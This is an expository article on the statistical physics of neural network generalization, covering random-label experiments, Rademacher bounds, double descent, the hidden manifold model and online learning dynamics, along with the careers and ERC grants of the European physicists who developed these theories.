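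Not everyone accepts the link between flatness and generalization. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) cites both a scale-invariant version of SAM and Diego Granziol's *Flatness is a false friend*. Other researchers assume the link, as in *Heavy-tailed update distributions arise from information-driven self-organization in nonequilibrium learning*, which attributes SGD's good generalization to its noise favoring flatter minima. As of 2026, the claim is best supported in shallow models, where physicists can calculate both local entropy and error. In deep networks it remains a correlation with some experimental support, mostly from image classifiers tested on the same kind of images they were trained on.

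## 2016 to 2021: why networks that can fit noise still generalize

Breiman asked in 1995 why networks with very many parameters do not overfit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the question much harder to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after replacing all 50,000 training labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels even though there was no longer any rule to learn.

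| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy with true labels. When trained on random labels, they did no better on test images than guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues used the same training procedure for both, and training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

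The networks in the table were trained without regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. With randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights, the Inception network's test accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.1%. Regularization therefore helped, but most of the network's ability to generalize did not come from it. Inception also fit random labels with the penalty on large weights, although AlexNet failed to.

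Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer ReLU network can fit arbitrary labels on $P$ inputs of dimension $N$ with only $2P+N$ weights. One such network projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, which takes $N$ weights. Each point then gets its own hidden unit, with a threshold just before that point. Moving to the next point on the line switches on one more unit, whose output weight can be set to give that point any label without changing the outputs for earlier points. For the CIFAR-10 training set, about 103,000 weights are enough.

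*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels memorize the labels but also learn properties of the images. This training sometimes helps when the networks later train on new images with true labels, and sometimes hurts because the later layers have become too specialized.

### Why the usual bounds became empty

Worst-case theory explains good generalization by the limited flexibility of a class of models. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with $N$ weights, it is $N$. With $P$ training examples, the gap between generalization error and training error is, with high probability, at most a constant times $\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{VC}}/P}$. Theorists call this a uniform bound because it holds for every setting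 of the weights at once.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure because it takes the actual inputs into account. Give each input $\mathbf x^\mu$ a random sign $\epsilon^\mu$, and look for the weights whose outputs $f_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf x^\mu)=\pm1$ agree best with these signs:

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E\,\max_{\mathbf w}\,\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\epsilon^\mu f_{\mathbf w}(\mathbf x^\mu).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$ equals 1 if the class can fit any random labels, and is close to 0 if it can fit them hardly better than chance. The generalization gap is at most $\mathfrak R$, plus a term that vanishes for large $P$.

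Zhang and colleagues had in effect measured the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R$. Their networks fitted random labels, so $\mathfrak R\approx1$, and a bound of 1 on an error rate is useless. Every uniform bound has this problem, because it may depend on the function class and the inputs but not on the labels. With random labels, the Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error. Any uniform bound for this network must therefore be at least 90 points with the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14.

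*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training only ever reached a small, simple part of the class, the network should have failed to fit the random labels. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) also finds that Rademacher complexity is usually too weak to capture what deep networks can do.

### A bound and a learning curve for the same perceptron

In his talk slides, Krzakala calls the fact that networks able to fit noise still generalize a "generalization crisis". He says in *Statistical Physics of Neural Nets* that physicists "do not like worst case analysis" and study models of data instead, which he illustrates with a cartoon of a spherical cow in a vacuum. Yet worst-case analysis and the physicists' approach share a central quantity.

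Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, start from the perceptron's energy, the number of training examples it gets wrong. Its lowest value for random labels is the ground-state energy. If the best weights get a fraction $e$ of random labels wrong, they agree with the rest, so

$$\mathfrak R=(1-e)-e=1-2e .$$

Physicists had thus been calculating Rademacher complexities since the 1980s without using the name. Gardner's capacity for the perceptron is 2, so $\mathfrak R=1$ for $\alpha<2$ and the bound gives no information there. The VC dimension is the size of the largest input set for which a network can fit every labeling, while the capacity is the largest size at which it can fit a typical labeling of a typical set. The capacity is at most twice the VC dimension, and exactly twice for the perceptron.

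Above $\alpha=2$, the complexity falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Abbara and colleagues use Hebb's rule to show that it cannot fall faster. Under this rule each example pushes its own output toward its label, so the perceptron fits even random labels somewhat better than chance, which gives

$$\mathfrak R\ \ge\ \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right)\approx\frac{0.8}{\sqrt\alpha}.$$

If another perceptron supplies the labels, the student can fit them all, so its training error is zero and $\mathfrak R$ bounds its generalization error. At four examples per weight, the bound is at least 38%, while a randomly chosen solution has an error of 14%. At 100 examples per weight, the bound is at least 8% and the random solution's error is 0.6%. The bound requires at least about 6,400 examples per weight to guarantee an error of 1%, while a random solution reaches 1% with about 60.

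This comparison is a little unfair to worst-case theory, which has a better bound for students without training errors. The textbook version bounds the error by about $2\log_2(2e\alpha)/\alpha$, which falls nearly as fast as the exact learning curve. But it guarantees 1% error only at about 2,800 examples per weight, more than 40 times the number actually needed. The comparison also favors the exact curve because that curve assumes a noiseless teacher with the same architecture as the student. Abbara and colleagues call the worst-case result pessimistic and the exact one optimistic.

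For a committee machine with $K$ hidden units, the bound can be uninformative even though the student generalizes well. Abbara and colleagues estimate that $\mathfrak R$ stays at 1 until $\alpha$, the number of examples per input dimension, reaches about $K\sqrt{\log K}$. The true error already falls as $K/\alpha$ once $\alpha$ is much larger than $K$.

The physicists could also use the connection to check calculations on their own models. Because $\mathfrak R$ falls as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, the error on random labels must approach one half at the same rate. The replica-symmetric calculation gives $\alpha^{-1/3}$ instead, so it must be wrong. One step of replica symmetry breaking gives the correct rate of $1/\sqrt\alpha$.

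### Double descent in least squares

Statisticians usually expected a model's error on new data to follow a U-shaped curve as the model grows, falling while the model is too simple and rising once it starts to fit noise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and others pointed out that the error of neural networks and some other methods falls a second time beyond the point where the model fits the training data perfectly, a pattern they named double descent.

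In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show that even linear regression behaves this way. The teacher has $N$ weights whose squares sum to $r^2$, and each label is the teacher's weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The student minimizes the squared training error. When there are fewer examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the student takes the shortest one. Gradient descent from zero finds this vector because each step adds only multiples of the training inputs, never a component perpendicular to them.

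For independent inputs of variance one, the error in excess of the unavoidable noise is

$$
\begin{cases}
r^2(1-\alpha)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} & \text{for } \alpha<1,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\alpha-1} & \text{for } \alpha>1.
\end{cases}
$$

The term $r^2(1-\alpha)$ is the error from the part of the teacher that lies outside the span of the training inputs. The $P$ inputs span a random $P$-dimensional subspace of the $N$ dimensions, which contains on average a fraction $\alpha$ of the teacher's squared length. The other terms come from the noise. Near $\alpha=1$, the student has barely enough weights to fit every noisy label, and they must be very large to do so. With many more weights than examples, the student can fit the labels using many small weights, which add less error on new inputs.

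For $r^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the formula gives the errors in the middle column below. The last column gives the errors for ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, with the penalty set to the best possible strength.

| Examples per weight | Shortest exact or least-squares fit | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 |
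| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

At 0.9 examples per weight, the student without a penalty does worse than one that ignores the data and always answers zero, which has an excess error of 1. Between 0.5 and 1 example per weight, more data increases the unpenalized student's error, which doesn't return to its level at 0.5 until there are 1.33 examples per weight. With the best penalty, the error has no peak. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best penalty always helps in this model and that it can be found by testing on held-out examples.

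The model reproduces the peak, but not the advantage of very large networks. If the number of examples stays fixed while the number of weights grows, $\alpha$ goes to zero and the student does no better than one that always answers zero. The advantage appears when the inputs have hidden structure. If every input component is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying variables, and the label depends on those variables, each additional component helps to average out the noise. For natural choices of the parameters, the error falls steadily as the model grows past the peak. For very large models, the best penalty is zero.

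### Random features and the jamming analogy

Linear regression describes a neural network when training hardly changes the weights. For small changes $\boldsymbol\beta$ from the random initial weights $\boldsymbol\theta_0$, the output is approximately

$$f(\mathbf x;\boldsymbol\theta_0+\boldsymbol\beta)\approx f(\mathbf x;\boldsymbol\theta_0)+\boldsymbol\beta\cdot\nabla_{\boldsymbol\theta} f(\mathbf x;\boldsymbol\theta_0).$$

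This is linear in $\boldsymbol\beta$, so the network performs regression on fixed random features, which are the components of the gradient. Researchers call this lazy training. Hastie and colleagues caution that the correspondence holds only in this regime, and that networks that learn their own features may behave quite differently.

The simplest model of this kind is a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) used the replica method to calculate its error for a wide range of loss functions. They did not prove their formula in general, but it agrees with a rigorous result for ridge regression with Gaussian features and with simulations in only 200 dimensions. It also reproduces the observation that orthogonal features work better than independent random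 ones.

The peak is in a different place with the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. Fitting the training data with least squares requires matching $P$ numbers exactly, which becomes possible when there are as many features as examples, while classification only requires getting the signs right. Gerace and colleagues find that the logistic peak occurs where a hyperplane can first separate the two classes perfectly. For random labels, this would happen at two examples per feature, which is Gardner's capacity.

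In both cases, the peak lies where it just becomes possible to satisfy all the constraints. Packings of grains have a similar threshold. At low density, the grains can be arranged in many ways without overlapping, but above a critical density overlaps are unavoidable and the packing becomes rigid, or jammed. The comparison is fairly close for the hinge loss, another loss for classification, because an example adds nothing to the loss once it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, just as two grains exert no force on each other until they touch.

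Matthieu Wyart's group at EPFL applied this picture to deep networks, building on Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi's analogy between jamming and the perceptron. As Gabrié and colleagues summarize the result, a large network has many weight settings with zero error, a small one has many isolated minima, and the change from one to the other is a jamming transition. Hastie and colleagues credit the group with finding a phenomenon closely related to double descent before Belkin's paper. The analogy predicts where the peak in test error should be, but does not by itself explain why even larger networks do better.

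### The hidden manifold model

Up to this point, most teacher-student models had inputs with independent components. The pixels of a photograph, however, are strongly correlated, and most combinations of pixel values do not form a recognizable image. In *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Mézard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 14 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in about 35. They also argue that a theorist who does not model the data is in effect assuming that an adversary chose the data.

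Their hidden manifold model starts from $D$ independent Gaussian numbers $c_r$, the latent variables. A fixed matrix $F$ and a nonlinear function $f$ turn these into an input with $N$ components:

$$x_i=f(u_i),\qquad u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^{D}F_{ir}c_r .$$

The teacher computes the label from the latent variables, but the student sees only $\mathbf x$. Similarly, a photograph's label depends on the object and not directly on each pixel. Random features fit the same equations if $\mathbf c$ is the real input and $\mathbf x$ is the output of the random first layer, so Gerace and colleagues could treat both problems with one formula.

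The components of $\mathbf x$ are correlated and not Gaussian, which would normally rule out an exact calculation. As in the simpler models, however, only weighted sums of the components affect the error. If the components are weakly correlated and no small group of them dominates, a version of the central limit theorem makes these sums Gaussian. Physicists call this Gaussian equivalence. The student then has the same error as one whose inputs are

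$$\tilde x_i=b_0+b_1u_i+b_*z_i,$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a standard Gaussian $u$, the coefficients are $b_0=\mathbb E f(u)$, $b_1=\mathbb E\,u f(u)$ and $b_*^2=\mathbb E f(u)^2-b_0^2-b_1^2$.

If $f$ is the sign function, for example, $b_0=0$, $b_1\approx0.80$ and $b_*^2\approx0.36$. About 64% of each component's variance then comes from a linear function of the latent variables, and the other 36% acts as noise, although the data contain no randomness beyond the latent variables. Gerace and colleagues accordingly find a double-descent peak even when the labels are noiseless.

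Goldt and colleagues used the equivalence to track the learning of a two-layer student that sees each example only once. Their equations closely matched a single training run with 10,000 input components and 100 latent variables. The final error grows with the number of latent variables, and the student learns simple functions before complicated ones. They observed the same order of learning on standard image data.

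The equivalence requires that the student's weights do not line up too closely with the columns of $F$. A student that concentrates on one latent variable may violate this condition, so the equivalence does not automatically cover networks that learn features. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020), Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues proved the equivalence for one-layer generators, under explicit conditions on the weights, and conjectured it for deep ones. Hong Hu and Yue Lu independently proved a slightly different version. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues tested the conjecture on inputs from deep image generators trained on CIFAR photographs. The predictions matched simulations for a two-layer student trained on each example once and for regression on fixed features. An artificial teacher still computed the labels from the generator's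 latent variables.

### What a guarantee and a prediction are each good for

The best argument for worst-case theory is that it needs no model of the data. A VC bound applies to photographs or sentences, whatever the rule behind the labels, as long as the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. If the bound is small, one can rely on it. A replica calculation gives no such guarantee, because its answer holds only for the data model the physicist chose, and real data may differ from that model in ways that change the answer.

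The best argument for typical-case theory is that it explains behavior that no such bound can reveal. A bound that falls steadily with the number of examples is compatible with the double-descent peak, but nobody could have predicted the peak from it. Comparing the upper bounds for two algorithms also doesn't show which algorithm is better, since either bound may be far from the true value. Gerace and colleagues thought it unclear which approach would lead to a complete theory of deep learning, and recommended pursuing both.

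Learning theorists can answer the main objection to their bounds by making a bound depend on the weights that training actually finds, instead of covering every function the network could represent. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the existing bounds of this type, which were based on the size of the weights, explained their results. But in 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a bound that relies on the flatness of the minimum. For networks with randomized weights that separated MNIST digits into two classes, the bound was clearly below the error rate of random guessing, though still several times the actual test error.

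Physicists answer that a wrong assumption about the data distribution matters less if many distributions lead to the same learning curve. They call this universality, and Gaussian equivalence is an example. Hastie and colleagues adopt universality as a hypothesis supported by several examples, and do not expect it to hold for every distribution or network.

Typical-case analysis and VC bounds can both hide failures on rare inputs, because both measure error as an average over new inputs. The word "typical" refers only to the training set. If one request in a million is dangerous and a system handles every such request wrongly, its error rises by only 0.0001 percentage points, even if the harm is great. Many safety failures are of this kind. Gaussian equivalence can make the problem worse, because such a small group of inputs barely changes the averages and correlations that determine the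 prediction.

Physicists can calculate some kinds of worst-case behavior exactly by making them part of the problem. Suppose an attacker may move each input a distance of 0.1 in any direction, which is tiny compared with an input's typical length of $\sqrt N$. The best attack on a perceptron pushes the input straight toward the decision boundary, so it succeeds on every correctly classified input within 0.1 of that boundary. For a student with an overlap of 0.9 with its teacher, the error rises from 14% to 19% if the original label still counts as correct. Later work extends such calculations to students trained to resist attacks. These calculations still average over inputs and cover only the attacks the physicist specifies in advance.

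## 2011 to 2026: the posts and European grants that built the groups

When Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová published the hidden manifold model in 2019, all four worked in or near Paris. By July 2023 they had all left for Trieste, Milan and Lausanne. They and their colleagues in France and Italy have won at least eight European Research Council (ERC) grants, whose public summaries describe the questions they proposed to answer.

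### From physics institutes to computing departments

Zecchina trained in Turin, first as an electronic engineer and then as a theoretical physicist. According to his Bocconi CV, he worked at ICTP in Trieste from 1997 to 2007, with long visits to Paris-Sud University between 2001 and 2004, when he and his colleagues developed survey propagation. He was then a professor at the Politecnico di Torino until February 2017, when he moved to Bocconi, a Milan university best known for economics. He holds a chair in machine learning there and has headed the new Computing Sciences department since 2022. According to Bocconi, Lucibello has directed its master's degree in artificial intelligence since 2026.

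Krzakala took his doctorate at Orsay, near Paris, in 2002 and spent the next two years in Parisi's group in Rome. His CV then lists posts at ESPCI, a Paris engineering school, and from 2013 at Sorbonne University and ENS. Zdeborová earned her doctorate in 2008 from both Paris-Sud and Charles University in Prague. After two years at Los Alamos, she worked from 2010 to 2020 for CNRS, the French national research organization, at the Institute of Theoretical Physics (IPhT) in Saclay. Both moved to EPFL in 2020. Her EPFL title is professor of physics and computer science, and he is a professor of physics and electrical engineering.

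Mézard, a former director of ENS, listed Bocconi as his affiliation by July 2023, in his talk slides *From Spin-Glass Theory to Machine Learning* (Mézard, 2023). He later took over a chair in computer science first held by Luca Trevisan, who died in 2024. Parisi joined him on stage for the inaugural lecture, according to Bocconi University's *Lectio Inauguralis Romeo and Enrica Invernizzi Foundation Chair in Computer Science*. Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina had shared the American Physical Society's Onsager Prize in 2016 for applying spin-glass ideas to computational problems.

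Paris also gained researchers. Biroli moved from IPhT to a professorship at ENS in 2018. Loureiro wrote his doctoral thesis at Cambridge on disordered quantum field theories, then worked as a postdoc at IPhT and in Krzakala's laboratory at EPFL. CNRS announced in *Choose France* that it had recruited him for the ENS computer science department through a program to attract AI researchers from abroad.

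In Trieste, Goldt joined SISSA's new data science group in 2020, after a doctorate in Stuttgart and a postdoc in Paris. He has led its Neural Network Theory group since then, according to Trieste Next's *Sebastian Goldt*. Barbier came to ICTP in 2019 and has had tenure there since 2022.

### Teachers and students

Many of these people have studied or worked in several of the same cities. Barbier took a master's degree in the physics of complex systems, taught jointly by universities in Paris, Turin and Trieste, which Zecchina coordinated from 2011 to 2014. He then did a doctorate under Krzakala at ENS and a postdoc at EPFL with Nicolas Macris, one of his coauthors on the proof of the replica formula. One of Barbier's doctoral students took the same master's degree, and a postdoc in Barbier's group had worked with Cocco and Monasson at ENS. The group also recruits from further away, including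 students from African master's programs who came to Trieste through an ICTP diploma course.

Krzakala's CV, from around November 2024, lists 25 former doctoral students and postdocs with their current employers. They include Barbier, Goldt and Loureiro, as well as Marylou Gabrié, now at the École Polytechnique near Paris, and Antoine Maillard, now at the French computing institute Inria. Luca Saglietti, who helped discover the dense clusters while in Turin, was a postdoc with Krzakala before going to Bocconi.

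Six of the 25 had left for Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Amazon, Huawei, Philips and the finance firm G-Research. The other 19 were at universities and research institutes. None worked at an organization devoted to AI safety, although an employer's name doesn't show what a researcher works on.

Summer schools have kept the groups in contact. Krzakala organized one on optimization and message passing at Les Houches in the French Alps in 2013, and edited the lecture notes with Zdeborová, Zecchina and Ricci-Tersenghi of Rome, among others. He organized another on spin glasses in 2014 and two on the theory of machine learning, in 2020 and 2022.

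### How the European Research Council chooses projects

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund basic research. Starting Grants go to researchers early in their careers and Advanced Grants to established ones. Applicants choose their own topics, and panels of scientists judge the proposals on scientific excellence alone. A panel first reads a short version of each proposal and the applicant's CV. If the applicant passes this step, the panel reads the full proposal, collects reports from outside experts and interviews the applicant.

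The ERC funded 494 of 3,474 proposals (14.2%) in the round in which Goldt won a Starting Grant, according to SISSA (2024).

The physicists often had to convince people from other fields. Krzakala's grant went through an engineering panel, Barbier's through the mathematics panel, Zecchina's through an interdisciplinary one, and Zdeborová's second grant through the computer science panel. Zecchina sat on the computer science panel for Advanced Grants from 2013 to 2018.

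### Eight grants

Most of the table comes from CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. The amounts for CHORAL and beyond2 come from Barbier's CV and SISSA.

| Holder | Project | Type | Years | € million | Main question or aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zecchina | OPTINF | Advanced | 2011–2016 | 1.26 | Better message-passing algorithms, and their use in biology |
| Biroli | Renormalization group theory of glassy systems | Starting | 5 years (2011 call) | – | How does a liquid turn into a glass? |
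| Krzakala | SPARCS | Starting | 2012–2017 | 1.08 | How few measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal? |
| Parisi | LoTGlasSy | Advanced | 2015 call | 1.76 | How do glasses behave at low temperature, and how do hard spheres jam? |
| Zdeborová | SMiLe | Starting | 2017–2023 | 1.35 | Why do deep networks work, and can message passing train them? |
| Barbier | CHORAL | Starting | 2022–2027 | 1.3 | When is it computationally hard to learn a good representation? |
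| Goldt | beyond2 | Starting | 5 years (2024 call) | 1.5 | What do networks learn from correlations among three or more inputs? |
| Zdeborová | SPASM-net | Advanced | 2024 call | – | How do networks learn to model sequences with attention? |

The grant holders' pages differ from the Commission's data on some points. Zecchina dates his grant 2011 to 2015, but *Optimization and inference algorithms from the theory of disordered systems*, an entry copied from the Commission's open data, gives an end date of June 2016. Krzakala's CV lists SPARCS as a Consolidator Grant (for mid-career researchers) of €1.37 million, while the copied entry *Statistical Physics Approach to Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* lists a Starting Grant of €1,077,960.

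The early projects were on subjects other than neural networks. Zecchina's abstract describes work on optimization and inference, with applications to molecular data, and Krzakala's describes work on compressed sensing. Both physicists extended their methods to learning while they held the grants, and both final reports list machine learning among the applications. Parisi's project remained focused on glasses, and its CORDIS report mentions neural networks only as an example of other complex systems that require the same techniques.

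SMiLe was the first of the eight to focus on deep learning. In her abstract, Zdeborová described deep learning as a largely empirical field without a theory of what it can and cannot do. She planned to model a multilayer network that learns features from data, and to calculate the model's phase diagram with the replica and cavity methods. She also wanted to develop fast message-passing algorithms for deep learning.

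She reports in CORDIS's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* that the project produced 32 journal papers and 23 papers at major machine learning conferences. She counts among its most prominent results the analysis of networks with one small hidden layer and a teacher of the same kind, which includes the committee machine. This is well short of a theory of networks with many layers. The project also found cases where bad local minima can trap gradient descent, but it avoids them when it starts from a random point.

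Barbier's project starts from the same limitation. Theorists could treat networks whose hidden layers were random, or much smaller or larger than the input, but many practical networks fit neither description. He proposed to work out where these networks have a hard phase. He planned to start with dictionary learning, in which an algorithm must find a set of basic patterns that combine to form the data, and build up to networks with several layers. According to CORDIS, the project has since overcome long-standing obstacles in related matrix problems where the number of hidden patterns grows with the dimension. ICTP (2025) advertised a postdoctoral position on the project for spring 2026.

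Goldt wants to drop the assumption that inputs are Gaussian. A network trained on Gaussian inputs has nothing to learn from relations among three or more input components. Real images have many such relations, and Gaussian equivalence discards them. Goldt asks how stochastic gradient descent finds them from few examples, and which of them shape the features a network learns. As part of the project, he also wants to study how interactions between nerve cells help the brain carry out its tasks.

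Funders other than the ERC also supported the groups. Capital Fund Management, a Paris investment firm, funded a chair at ENS that brought Krzakala €200,000 a year from 2016 to 2020, and paid for a post that Barbier held there. While Switzerland was outside the EU's research program, established researchers at its universities could not apply for ERC Advanced Grants, so the Swiss National Science Foundation offered its own grants. Krzakala won one in the last round, according to EPFL (2025). Recent EPFL papers also list grants from the Simons Foundation, a private American funder.

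### Safety, robustness and emergence in the grant texts

Seven of the abstracts, all but SPASM-net's, can be compared directly. None of them mentions robustness, alignment, distribution shift or goal misgeneralization. Only Goldt's mentions the safety of AI. In its last sentence on CORDIS, he writes that insights from the theory he wants to build "might facilitate the safe deployment of neural networks in high-stakes applications", but he does not name a kind of failure that the project would study.

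EPFL's news item *IC research back on the European stage* presents SPASM-net as a response to a lack of understanding of how to train networks with less energy, smaller data sets and greater robustness. It adds that theoretical principles are crucial for "even more efficient, reliable, and safer AI applications". Because this is the university's account, it does not show how much weight Zdeborová gave to safety in her application.

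The public justification for her first grant, SMiLe, changed more than its research questions. The abstract, from the 2016 call, does not mention safety. In the final report, which covers the period up to February 2023, she hopes that better theory will make it possible to build "safer, more reliable and more performant systems". But the results she lists are about learning curves, hard phases, very large networks and gradient descent. None is about a system that fails when its inputs change or that pursues the wrong goal.

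Emergence is a research question, and not just a possible benefit, in Loureiro's project MAPLE (Mathematical Analysis of Pattern Learning and Extraction), which the French national research agency selected for a grant in 2025. The project's three core questions are how the "emergent capabilities" of neural networks arise from feature learning, how networks adapt to the structure of data, and how the choice of architecture affects what they learn.

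The absence of a word from an ERC abstract is weak evidence about what a researcher cares about. Abstracts are only a few paragraphs long, and applicants are judged on the science, so they gain little by listing social benefits. Zecchina, Biroli and Krzakala applied between 2010 and 2012, before deep learning became widespread, and nobody would expect them to discuss the safety of neural networks. Its absence from Barbier's 2021 application is somewhat more informative.

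An abstract is better evidence of what the applicant offered to work on. The ERC calls did not prescribe a subject, so an applicant could have proposed a theory of goal misgeneralization or of failures under distribution shift. In these seven abstracts, the physicists instead proposed to study glasses, algorithms, the amount of data needed for learning, and the features that networks learn. Such work may still help with safety, as Goldt suggests. But an applicant can easily add a closing sentence about safe deployment, so its presence is also weak evidence of a safety motive.

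## 2018 to 2026: networks that learn features

Random-feature models reproduce double descent, but because their hidden features never change, they learn some simple rules very inefficiently. For $N=1{,}000$ inputs, a polynomial of degree two has about $N^2/2 = 500{,}000$ coefficients, and one of degree three has about $N^3/6 \approx 167$ million. A teacher that applies a cubic function to one weighted sum of the inputs has only 1,000 weights, but a student with generic fixed features can't exploit this because it can't align its features with the teacher's direction.

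Hugo Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová compared kernel methods, which are regressions on fixed features, with trained networks in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023). Their teachers had hidden layers about as wide as the input. When the number of examples is proportional to $N$, kernel methods do as well as any student can. With on the order of $N^2$ examples, kernel methods learn only a quadratic approximation of the teacher, while trained networks showed errors that went to zero. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues gave a random-feature model about three times as many features as a two-layer network had weights, and the best trained network still had a lower error.

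A theory of feature learning therefore has to predict which directions the hidden weights find, and after how many examples.

### Saad and Solla's equations

In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla worked out how to follow the hidden weights of a two-layer network during training. The student has $K$ hidden units with weight vectors $\mathbf w_k$, and the teacher has $M$ units with weight vectors $\mathbf w^*_m$. Each network adds up the outputs of its hidden units. On an input $\mathbf x$, the units compute the sums

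$$\lambda_k=\frac{\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf x}{\sqrt N},\qquad \rho_m=\frac{\mathbf w^*_m\cdot\mathbf x}{\sqrt N},$$

and pass them through a smooth function $\phi$. Let $\Delta$ be the teacher's output minus the student's. A step of gradient descent on the squared error then changes the weights by

$$\mathbf w_k \;\to\; \mathbf w_k+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,\Delta\,\phi'(\lambda_k)\,\mathbf x ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf w^*_m/N$ shows that the overlap $R_{km}=\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf w^*_m/N$ changes by $\frac{\eta}{N}\Delta\,\phi'(\lambda_k)\rho_m$. A single example hardly matters, but $N$ examples together change the overlap by an amount of order one, and their random fluctuations average out. With $\alpha$, the number of examples divided by $N$, as the time, the overlaps follow

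$$\frac{dR_{km}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\Delta\,\phi'(\lambda_k)\,\rho_m\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{kl}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\langle\Delta\,[\phi'(\lambda_k)\lambda_l+\phi'(\lambda_l)\lambda_k]\rangle+\eta^2\langle\Delta^2\phi'(\lambda_k)\phi'(\lambda_l)\rangle .$$

Here $Q_{kl}=\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf w_l/N$ is the overlap of two student units, and the brackets are averages over a new input.

The derivation requires that the student see each example only once. Each new input is then independent of the current weights, so the averages on the right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps, as they do for the perceptron. *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) points out that the student also then descends the generalization error on average, rather than the loss on a fixed training set.

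When the teacher and student each have four hidden units, the equations track 26 overlaps instead of the student's weights, whatever the number of inputs $N$. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that the difference between a training run and the equations' predictions shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. Their proof assumes that the activation function $\phi$ is bounded and smooth, which excludes ReLUs. With 784 inputs, the predicted error closely matched that of a single run.

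### The plateau

In these networks the error typically falls at first, then stays almost constant for a long time, and finally drops sharply. During this plateau, every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. Saad and Solla's explanation, summarized in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026), is that this symmetric state is an unstable fixed point of the equations. Small differences between student units grow exponentially until each unit aligns with a particular teacher unit. Replica calculations had also found this specialization for fixed training sets.

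Random starting weights differ in their overlaps by only about $1/\sqrt N$. These differences grow exponentially and take a time proportional to $\log N$ to become large, so the plateau lasts for on the order of $N\log N$ examples. In this model, the error stays flat and then drops suddenly, even though the units move apart throughout the plateau.

Goldt and colleagues used the equations to ask whether gradient descent by itself keeps oversized networks from overfitting. They gave the student more hidden units than the teacher and added a little noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. When only the first layer learns, a network with sigmoidal units ends up, for small $\eta$, with the error

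$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sigma^2\eta}{2\pi}\left(K-M+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

When only the first layer learns, a student with five units trained by a teacher with two has 3.6 times the final error of a student with two. The three extra units have no teacher unit to match and only pick up noise. When both layers learn, the error stays constant or even falls as the student grows. Goldt and colleagues found signs that sigmoidal students then average over several units that have learned the same feature. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain why large networks generalize.

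### Easy and hard targets

A target is single-index if it depends on one weighted sum of the inputs, $y=f(z)$ with $z=\mathbf w^*\cdot\mathbf x/\sqrt N$, and multi-index if it depends on a few such sums. The perceptron is single-index, and a committee machine with a fixed number of hidden units is multi-index.

How quickly online gradient descent finds the direction $\mathbf w^*$ depends on the shape of $f$. Any reasonable $f$ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, the first three of which are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. These polynomials are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. If a student unit with overlap $R$ computes the same function $f$, the average product of the two outputs is

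$$\langle f(\lambda)f(z)\rangle=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}R^\ell ,$$

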